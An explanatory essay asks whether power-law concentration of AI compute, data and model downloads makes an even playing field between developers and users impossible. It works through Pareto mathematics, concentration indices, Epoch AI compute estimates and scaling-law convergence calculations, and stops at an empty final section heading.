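# Does a power-law distribution of AI resources make an even playing field between developers and users impossible?

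## What do "power law" and "even playing field" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants need a great deal of specialised computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Everyone else rents access to those companies' systems or downloads a free one. Many observers call this concentration a "power law", a statistical pattern in which a few actors hold much of the total. Some conclude that ordinary people and businesses can never deal with AI companies on equal terms. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "power law" and "even playing field" mean.

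A *developer* is a company or group that trains AI models, and the leading developers are the few with the strongest models. A *user* is anyone who uses a model without having trained it, from a student with a chatbot to a firm that builds products on a rented model. *Compute* is the computing power used for AI. *Training* builds a model, and *inference* runs the finished model to produce answers. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability of its time, and an *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

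### The claim and its rivals

The strongest form of the claim is that steep inequality is normal in any system where success breeds success, and that AI makes it steeper. The first part predates the AI boom. Edge's *Inverse Power Laws*, an essay whose examples include film openings, web traffic and the sizes of lakes, treats power-law distributions as a natural law and adds that "there need be no conspiracy to skew the rewards". Saloi (2026) argues in *Death of the middle* that geography, shelf space and scarce capital used to keep outcomes close together, and that AI lets talent and money scale past those limits.

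In *AI -> inequality++*, the blogger near grants the optimists' main point, that AI tools are available to everyone, but still expects inequality to grow. Gyms are also available to more or less everyone, yet a small part of the population is several times stronger than average. near estimates that a few thousand people already get productivity gains worth six or seven figures a year from ChatGPT, probably more than 100 times the median gain. On this view, free models may help start-ups keep up with incumbents, but they will not help most people keep up with technology. near concludes that power laws are hard to escape, "even if you have ai. especially if you have ai." The numbers are one person's impressions, and near also expects the floor to keep rising in absolute terms. The argument is still the hardest one to answer, because wider access does not address it.

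Milder versions are common. Rask's *Why AI is the mother of all power laws* (2026), a newsletter for Australian investors, calls AI "a power law staked on another power law". Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes frontier models built for coding, research and cybersecurity work that most Americans will never see. Fortune reports similar worries from the economist Joseph Stiglitz and from Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. Fink told an audience at Davos that the early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure.

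*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) defends one rival answer, that capability converges because each further unit of compute improves a model less, so cheap models end up close to expensive ones. The other rival answer is that access depends more on decisions than on the distribution. Konwinski argues this from the history of the internet in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, and the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) implies it by treating concentration as a default outcome that policy can change.

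### Four meanings of an even playing field

People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether the playing field is even, because "even playing field" has at least four meanings.

*Equal resources* would mean that users have about as much compute, data and money as developers do. A hospital that rents a model, for example, would need data centres comparable to the ones the model runs in. Talk of power laws most naturally suggests this meaning of "even playing field", though hardly anyone asks for customers in other industries to match their suppliers' resources.

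*Equal access* means that everyone can use the same model, at the same time, on the same terms. A developer can deny equal access by keeping its best model in-house for some months, giving chosen partners a head start, or attaching conditions. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade the model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Equal access does not require equal resources. For example, a household and a factory can buy the same electricity from a utility much larger than either.

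*Open competition* means that an outsider can catch up with the leaders. The Institute for New Economic Thinking uses the phrase in this sense when it suggests that mandatory sharing of training data "could level the playing field". Sharing would directly benefit rival developers. People who don't intend to train a model would benefit only indirectly, through lower prices and more choice.

*Adequate access* means that the AI a user can get is good enough for the user's purpose. A clinic summarising its letters may lose nothing by using a model a year behind the best. The standard is higher when the user has to beat an opponent. A bank defending its network needs a model good enough to counter the attackers it faces, and if they have the frontier model, adequate access is nearly the same as equal access.

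If an even playing field means equal resources, a power law in resources rules it out by definition. For each of the other meanings, the argument depends on a further fact: that owners withhold their best models or sell them on worse terms, that newcomers cannot catch up, or that the models within reach are too weak for the job. near's argument from gyms is about equal outcomes, which none of the four meanings requires.

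### The power-law distribution

Let X be an actor's holding of some resource, say compute, and let m be the smallest holding to which the pattern applies. X has a power-law distribution, or Pareto distribution, if the fraction of actors with more than x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a), for x ≥ m.

The number a is the *tail exponent*. Each time the threshold x doubles, the fraction of actors above it shrinks by the same factor, 2^a. Most familiar quantities, such as human height, do not behave this way. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

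For a > 1 there is a simple formula for how much the top holds. Actors above a threshold x make up a fraction p = (x/m)^(−a) of the population. Adding up their holdings gives them a share (x/m)^(1−a) of the total. Eliminating x leaves

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a).

Newman derives the same result with an exponent larger by 1, because Newman's exponent describes the probability density and a describes the fraction above a threshold. Some worked values:

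| Tail exponent a | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 86% | 66% |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% |

The second row is the 80/20 rule. The pattern repeats within the top group, so with a = 1.16, the top 4% hold 64% of everything and the top 0.8% hold 51%. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the formula fails. Newman shows that when a is below 1, any fixed top fraction, even the top 1%, comes to hold nearly the whole total as the population grows.

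All five rows are power laws, but the share held by the top 1%, shown in the last column, ranges from a twentieth to two thirds. Anyone who argues from a power law in AI resources therefore has to specify the exponent.

AI researchers also use "power law" to mean a *scaling law*, the measured relation in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. This is different from a power-law distribution, which describes how holdings vary among actors. A scaling law could hold even if every developer owned the same amount of compute.

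### How such distributions arise

The best-known mechanism for producing a power law is *preferential attachment*, in which whatever is already large attracts most of what is new. The statistician Udny Yule used it in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera contain so many species, and Herbert Simon extended it in 1955 to word frequencies, city populations, incomes and scientific papers. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) describes a version for web pages. At each step, a new page appears with one link. With probability r, the link points to a page picked at random. Otherwise, it points to an existing page chosen with probability proportional to the number of links already pointing to that page. After many steps, the number of links to each page follows a power law with tail exponent 1/(1 − r).

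That little formula cuts both ways. Any value of r short of 1 produces a power law, which supports the view that the pattern is hard to escape. But the exponent moves a lot. If half the links go to random pages, a is 2; if a third do, a is 1.5; if a tenth do, it is about 1.1. By the table above, in a pure power law, the top 1% would then hold 10%, 22% or 66%. If customers picked AI providers in this way, it would matter a great deal how many of them tested the alternatives and how many just took the popular one. (This is a model of links, and nobody should read market shares off it.)

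Under a second mechanism, *proportional growth*, some firms end up vastly larger than others purely through runs of good years rather than favouritism. In this model, which the economist Robert Gibrat described around 1930, each firm's size changes every year by a random percentage, and large firms draw from the same percentages as small ones. After many years, a firm's size is its starting size multiplied by many random factors. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and sums of many independent random terms tend towards a bell curve. When the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, size itself has a *lognormal* distribution.

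A lognormal distribution is heavily skewed but not a power law. Its mean and variance are always finite, and its extreme tail eventually thins out faster than any power law's. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal bends downwards. The bend can be very hard to see. For a product of 100 random factors, each typically varying up or down by a factor of about 2.7, Newman finds that the data would have to span more than four orders of magnitude before the curvature showed.

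The two processes are also closely related. Proportional growth produces a lognormal distribution of firm sizes, but if firms cannot shrink below some minimum size, it produces a true power law. Mitzenmacher remarks that "seemingly trivial variations" in a model can determine which distribution results, and thinks this is why researchers in many fields have argued over which one fits.

### Why a handful of firms cannot settle the question

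Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explain how to test properly for a power law. They fit the best power law to the data, generate many artificial data sets from that fit, and check how often the artificial sets fit a power law less closely than the real data do. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with other distributions, such as the lognormal.

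The test needs a lot of data. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 observations for a reliable exponent, and distinguishing a power law from other distributions takes more. When they drew samples of 100 or fewer from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the test could not rule out a power law for any of the three. They then applied the method to 24 real data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the test. The lognormal was a possible alternative for all but one of the 24, and the power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text.

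The wealth of the 400 richest Americans was among the data sets that failed the test. In an earlier review, Newman had fitted a power law to the same magazine list from October 2003, with a tail exponent of about 1.09, and had used wealth to illustrate how top-heavy such distributions are. However, none of the other distributions that Clauset and colleagues tried fit the list well either.

There are far fewer than 100 leading AI developers, or even 50. Their compute holdings may well look like a power law on a graph, but so would samples from many other distributions. This uncertainty does little to make an even playing field more plausible. Clauset and colleagues accept that for some purposes only a heavy tail matters, and a developer with 1,000 times a rival's compute is just as far ahead under a lognormal. But the uncertainty does weaken the claim that an even playing field is mathematically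 impossible, because a conclusion about AI cannot rest on a property of power laws if nobody can show that AI resources follow one. It also makes forecasts less reliable, since two curves that agree over the observed range can give enormously different sizes for the next giant.

With so few firms, it is simpler to measure concentration directly, usually with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, four equal firms give 2,500, and a hundred equal firms give 100. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. If four firms hold 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, the HHI is 3,280, and the largest firm contributes 2,304 of it. The index does not assume any particular shape for the distribution, but the analyst must decide which firms belong to the market.

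### What a power law leaves open

In that last example, each firm's share is the leader's share divided by the firm's rank, a pattern that often turns up in lists of cities. Suppose the firms are developers, the shares are shares of compute, and the four change places every year:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Year 2 | 12% | 48% | 24% | 16% |
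| Year 3 | 16% | 12% | 48% | 24% |
| Year 4 | 24% | 16% | 12% | 48% |

The distribution is identical in every row, so the HHI is 3,280 each year. But each developer averages exactly 25% over the four years. Someone who saw only the sorted shares could not tell this industry from one in which A leads permanently.

Cities show something similar on a longer timescale. The geographer Michael Batty's "rank clocks" trace each city's rank through time, and Digital Urban (2010) reports that the overall size curve stays regular for centuries while individual cities rise and fall. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) argues that a model of city growth therefore has to explain sudden shocks as well as the stable curve. In *Dynamics of ranking*, Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021) object more generally that proportional growth and preferential attachment account for heavy tails at a single moment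 but fail to reproduce how members of a list move up and down it.

None of this makes constant rotation likely. Iñiguez and colleagues followed 30 rankings of universities, companies, languages, athletes and other things, and in most of them the top places were stable. Five of the rankings had no new entrants during the period studied. Turnover in the Fortune 500, which ranks American companies by revenue, came mainly from new firms replacing ones that dropped off the list. A commentary in APS Physics on a separate study of six rankings includes companies' market value among the cases where the leaders tend to keep their places. The table above therefore shows what is possible, but the actual movement will probably be smaller.

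Some writers expect no rotation. In a scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the distribution of wealth freezes after very advanced AI arrives, so those who were already rich stay rich forever and those without capital stay poor. This is a much stronger claim than a power law and needs its own argument, because it fixes who occupies each place as well as how large the places are. Even if rotation does happen, every column in the table is a developer, so changes among the four could satisfy open competition without giving users anything directly.

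The distribution also doesn't show how much advantage the resource gives. In year 1, developer A has four times D's compute. That could give A a model four times as useful, one that most customers cannot tell from D's, or one with a small edge that wins every contest between the two. Gundlach and colleagues model one developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year and another whose budget stays at $1,000, and find that the gap in prediction error first widens and then shrinks. They warn, though, that prediction error may be a poor guide to relative performance in competitive settings. People can also benefit from compute they don't own, for example by renting a few seconds on someone else's AI chips, so the distribution of ownership may be far steeper than the distribution of use.

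## How unequally are compute, data and model use distributed?

Compute is the easiest AI resource to count because it comes as chips, which only a few companies sell. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are the largest American *hyperscalers*, companies that run data centres on an enormous scale. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

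*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the share of AI supercomputer computing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. Universities can rent time on companies' machines, so use has probably shifted less than ownership.

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns them. It estimates how many chips the main manufacturers have sold, then divides those among buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' research and each buyer's capital spending. It converts the chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to how fast a chip does real work. The count leaves out smuggled chips in China and, as Epoch AI notes, chips that Meta and Microsoft design for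 themselves. Neither omission looks big enough to change the overall result. Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that over 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, compared with roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### Who uses the chips

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own models for businesses. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Meta also needs many of its chips to choose the posts and adverts people see.

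Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, counting everything that five leading developers run for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
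| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses this capacity to estimate how many chips OpenAI could run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) checks the estimate against a second one, based on a reported cloud bill of $16 billion and plausible hourly prices, and the two are broadly similar. The evidence on Anthropic is patchier and includes an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts from an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and discards the top and bottom 5% of results to get an interval. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are very wide because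 Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips.

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is likely but not certain. The medians in the table, published in September, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38% of them. If new chips take six months, about 12 million were running, and the five had 51%. Neither percentage includes the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5% of the world total.

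The rest of the world's compute probably goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. So the 71% is not the leading developers' share. OpenAI, which rents its models to businesses, itself rents compute, though on a very large scale.

The companies that rent compute are growing quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's compute reach about 80% within five years if these growth rates continue. Epoch AI doubts that chip production could keep up with such growth unless AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

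### A rank-size test

A power law makes a prediction about any ranked list. If N actors follow a power-law distribution with tail exponent a, the expected number above size x is N(x/m)^(−a). Setting that number equal to r gives the approximate size of the r-th largest actor, x_r = m(N/r)^(1/a). The largest is therefore bigger than the r-th by a factor of

x₁/x_r = r^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is *Zipf's law*, the pattern in the earlier example of four developers. The fifth actor is then a fifth the size of the first. In Epoch AI's medians, the first developer has only 2.8 times as much compute as the fifth. Solving 5^(1/a) = 2.8 gives a tail exponent a of about 1.5.

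The next table compares the medians with three patterns, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The second power law and the equal-steps pattern are set to match the first and fifth developers, so they can be tested only on the middle three rows.

| Rank | Median estimate | Zipf's law (a = 1) | Power law with a ≈ 1.5 | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,743 | 1,743 | 1,743 | 1,743 |
| 2 | 1,583 | 872 | 1,113 | 1,461 |
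| 3 | 1,190 | 581 | 856 | 1,179 |
| 4 | 996 | 436 | 711 | 897 |
| 5 | 615 | 349 | 615 | 615 |

Equal steps fit the list best by a wide margin, but that isn't enough to conclude that AI developers follow a law of equal steps. For the same reason, the list isn't enough to infer a power law.

The estimates are also imprecise. Based on the ends of the two intervals, OpenAI could have had anywhere from 1.8 to 4.0 times SpaceXAI's compute, which corresponds to tail exponents from 2.8 down to 1.2. In a pure power law, the top 1% would hold about 5% of the total with an exponent of 2.8 and about half with an exponent of 1.2.

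Even with perfect measurements, the gap between the largest and fifth-largest developers could be this narrow by chance. If the true tail exponent were 1, each of the four developers above the fifth would have a probability of 1/2.83 of being at least 2.83 times its size. The probability that none of the four was that large would be (1 − 1/2.83)⁴, or about 18%, so the medians do not refute Zipf's law either. Estimates from longer lists can also be unstable. *On the universality of rank distributions of website popularity* describes values of 1/a from 0.60 to 1.03 for the popularity of web documents and suggests that sample size may be part of the reason.

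The medians show that no developer had far more compute than the others at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 28% of the five's combined compute. The gap between a leading developer and everyone else, which the medians don't measure, is far greater. A university group with 100 H100 chips would have about one six-thousandth of SpaceXAI's compute.

### Concentration along the supply chain

The developers in turn depend on suppliers with even fewer competitors. Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) calculated the HHI at each stage of the supply chain. The last column here shows 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same HHI.

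| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

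American competition authorities treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the two stages closest to users fall below the threshold and the others are far above it. The scores are lower bounds because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the sources group together. The cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for computing capacity, but Epoch AI's ownership estimates suggest a similar level. If Google has 25% of the world's chips, Meta has 10%, and the other three hyperscalers split another 36% evenly, those five companies alone produce an HHI of about 1,160. An uneven split would raise it.

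I would put much less weight on the score for model use.

It comes from a single day's figures at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one platform. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and businesses that buy directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter as a source for *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because it has a limited range of models and users and leans towards models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Revenue shares are a better guide to who dominates the market.

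The choice of unit matters as much as the source. Akimitsu also counts the frontier models each developer released in 2025, which gives an HHI of only about 490. Grouping the same models by country gives nearly 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 48% of them and American ones 41%.

Akimitsu argues that the main danger at the concentrated stages is a refusal to supply, more than a high price. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price adds only θ% to that cost. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need and that comes almost entirely from China, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price barely makes the chip more expensive. An export ban, like the one China imposed on the United States in 2024, is more serious because the chips can't be made without gallium. A refusal to supply could also end equal access to AI models.

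Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, where they measure concentration by counting relationships between organisations. They started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents, and used a language model to extract the relationships. On the 10,000-point scale, the HHI is 540 for compute and hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. Hardware is again more concentrated than models, which supports Akimitsu's ordering, but the levels are not comparable because Cen and colleagues give a small pilot project the same weight as a multi-billion-dollar chip order. They expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

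They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies has risen, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But the equivalent number of equal firms has also risen, which means that the HHI has fallen. All three can happen when many small companies join a network, because the newcomers make the whole population more unequal even if no leader gains share.

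### Data

Data has no standard unit like the H100-equivalent for compute, and a gigabyte of expert-written answers may be worth more than a terabyte of web pages. Comparing who can access which kinds of data is therefore more useful than comparing volumes.

Public web pages are the most widely available training data, but the right to train on them is in dispute. Cen and colleagues' records include a Munich court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright in training GPT-4, and a suit in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs. Websites can also ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, or block them. Paywalls, login pages and bot detection stopped Cen and colleagues' own research software from reading some documents. A new block harms latecomers most, because a developer that copied the pages earlier may still have them.

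Developers can buy some of the data they cannot collect themselves. Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data, has supplied Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Smaller developers can in principle buy data licences and labelling too, but a developer with a billion users can spread the cost over far more customers than a start-up can.

Data that its owner never sells, such as Google's search records or private activity on Meta's social networks, may be the most unequally distributed kind. User data can also improve the products that collect it. Of the parts Cen and colleagues examined, the data network has the lowest Gini coefficient, at 0.764, with the top 10% of companies holding 71% of relationships. But their figures largely miss unsold data, because data that stays inside one company creates no relationship to count.

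Outsiders also know less than they used to about what models are trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Without the training data, anyone can still run a model, but reproducing it or checking what it learned from is much harder.

### Downloads of open models

Longpre and colleagues had access to the full download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Their data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day. Because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using, many of their comparisons include only models less than a year old.

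Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify, prompted a surge of volunteer development. Concentration fell sharply, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again around the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which took 14% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues see a cycle in which a new technology spreads downloads across more developers, and the leaders of the next wave then concentrate them again. Five years of data contain roughly one such cycle, so it is too early to call it a regular pattern.

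The recent rise in concentration started from a low level. The squared download shares of the ten most downloaded model publishers in the year to August 2025 add up to an HHI of about 460. The largest, with 16% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would change the ranking.

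Model use appears to be distributed far more unequally among individual models than among publishers. *The AI Community Building the Future* (2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found that 71% had no downloads, while about 1% accounted for 99% of the total. That 1% is almost 3,500 models, so users still had plenty of popular ones to choose from.

### Which of these are power laws?

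Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied the compute used to train 296 notable models between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of the total went into the eleven models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They found that, across the years, models up to a fraction s of the largest one's size received a share s^k of all training compute, with k between about 0.9 and 1.1.

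The rule contains a power but does not describe a usual power-law distribution. When k = 1, each tenfold size band receives ten times as much compute as the band below it, but its models are also ten times as large, so every band contains about the same number of models. In a power-law distribution, the number would fall as size increased. The rule implies a tail exponent of 1 − k, or roughly zero, with a ceiling at the largest model. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear which standard distribution fits the data, if any does. Their database also misses many small models, and including them would make the distribution somewhat less top-heavy.

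In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) fit a power law to the number of models that developers build directly on each existing model. Their network contains 685,139 models from Hugging Face, 44% of which belong to a single connected family. For models with at least five direct descendants, they estimate an exponent of 1.92. If this is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual, the tail exponent is 0.92.

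A value below 1 is extreme, and the simple version of preferential attachment cannot produce it. But the estimate is close enough to 1 that a small error could explain the mismatch.

The fit looks good by eye, and the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions is about two percentage points. Whether that is small enough depends on how many models are in the tail. Ruling out a lognormal would require the full test that Clauset and colleagues describe.

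The number of descendants per open model is therefore the best candidate for a power law in AI, though a provisional one. It measures which models developers build on, not how many people use them. The evidence establishes that chip ownership, developers' use of compute, the supply chain, data and downloads are concentrated, but not that they follow a power law.

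## How much capability does extra compute buy?

A developer with a hundred times a rival's compute gets a model that is less than a hundred times better. Scaling laws, the second kind of power law in this debate, give a rough idea of how much extra compute improves a model, although they describe its prediction error rather than its usefulness.

A language model in training reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka explains that a model is scored on the sentence "I really like chocolate" by the probability it gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. The *loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

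A scaling law relates the loss L to C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the *reducible loss*. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7.

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Gain from the last hundredfold increase |
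|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 7.8% | |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 12.0% | 0.43 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 14.9% | 0.21 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 16.5% | 0.10 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.155), or 0.49, so the absolute reduction shrinks as compute grows. A developer with 100 times its rival's compute has a loss 0.43 lower than the rival's if the rival has 10^20 operations, but only 0.10 lower if the rival has 10^24.

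These results depend heavily on the exponent. Jared Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.057 in an earlier scaling law, from 2020. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute removes only 23% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 190,000 times the compute instead of 87 times.

### A growing budget against a fixed one

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 for training, enough for about 10^20 operations. One keeps the same budget. The other raises it 3.57-fold a year, their estimate of how fast spending on the largest models grew between 2010 and 2022. Each year, both developers get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar from cheaper hardware, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The *effective compute* of the fixed budget therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and that of the growing budget 14-fold.

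Write h, a and s for the yearly growth factors of hardware, algorithms and spending, and C₀ for the compute that both start with. The gap in loss after t years is

G(t) = A·[(h·a)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(h·a·s)^t·C₀]^(−α).

It starts at zero, widens as the budgets pull apart, and then narrows as both developers approach the floor.

| Year | Growing budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
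|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Setting the derivative of G to zero gives the time at which the gap is widest:

t* = ln[ln(h·a·s) / ln(h·a)] / (α·ln s).

That is 3.3 years with these parameters and 9.1 years with the 2020 exponent. Gundlach and colleagues give the second figure as about ten years. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* reports "roughly five years", which does not match the published parameters. Neither A nor C₀ appears in the formula, so the wait is the same for any starting budget, counted from the year when that budget could still buy a frontier model. That year was 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to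 $50,000 that GPT-2 cost to train, which puts the widest gap in the early to mid-2020s.

Spending cannot grow at this pace for long. By year 20 the second developer would be paying $113 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output. But this limit barely weakens the argument, because Gundlach and colleagues find little change in the gap when growth slows or stops after five years. If growth stops completely, the gap in year 10 is 0.06 instead of 0.09.

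Solving the same equations for time shows a more serious problem: the fixed-budget developer needs 1.93 years to make the progress that its rival makes in one. In year 10 it reaches the level its rival had in year 5.2, so it is 4.8 years behind, and by year 15 it is 7.2 years behind. The lag keeps growing as long as the rival's spending does. The ratio of their reducible losses also grows, from 1 at the start to about 7 in year 10. The two developers therefore converge only in absolute loss, and whether that helps anyone depends on how much the last few hundredths of loss matter.

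### Running a model instead of training one

Most people only want to run a model, and the calculation is much more favorable for them. Gundlach and colleagues assume a user can spend a fixed amount per token, one cent per million tokens in their example. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its number of *parameters*, the values that training sets. Using the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices have fallen, they infer that the number of effective parameters a user can run for the same money grows ninefold each year.

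Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so someone who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets the benefit of 100 times as much training compute. The size of the model a user can afford to run grows 9-fold a year. With the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, the effective compute behind that model grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year. The frontier grows 14-fold, so the user gains on it by a factor of 16 a year. A user who starts with a thousandth of the frontier model's effective compute catches up in about two and a half years, and then stops gaining on the frontier because nobody can run a better model than the best one in existence.

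The exact speed is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues concede that they count a little of the algorithmic progress twice, and a price fall as steep as ninefold a year may not continue. The calculation also covers only the cost of running a model. If the owner keeps the best model in-house, a user with plenty of money still can't run it. Even at a fixed price per token, answers cost more from models that reason at great length before replying.

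### The evidence on convergence

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second calculation with data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023–24 and then narrowed rapidly. They had expected the most expensive systems to extend their lead because those systems can do more reasoning.

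This is decent evidence that a modest budget buys more than it used to, but weaker evidence about capability in general, because an exam has a maximum score. Once the best models score near the maximum, the gap between them and cheaper models can only shrink, even if the models would be far apart on harder questions.

The training calculation has less support. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts instead, which are public only for open-weight models. They call the results inconclusive and say, tentatively, that the gap between small models and the best ones looks constant or growing. A growing gap would not yet refute their theory. They estimate that models with seven billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, so their formula predicts that the gap for that size will widen until around 2027 and then narrow. Because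 the data end in 2025, they provide little support for this prediction.

### From loss to usefulness

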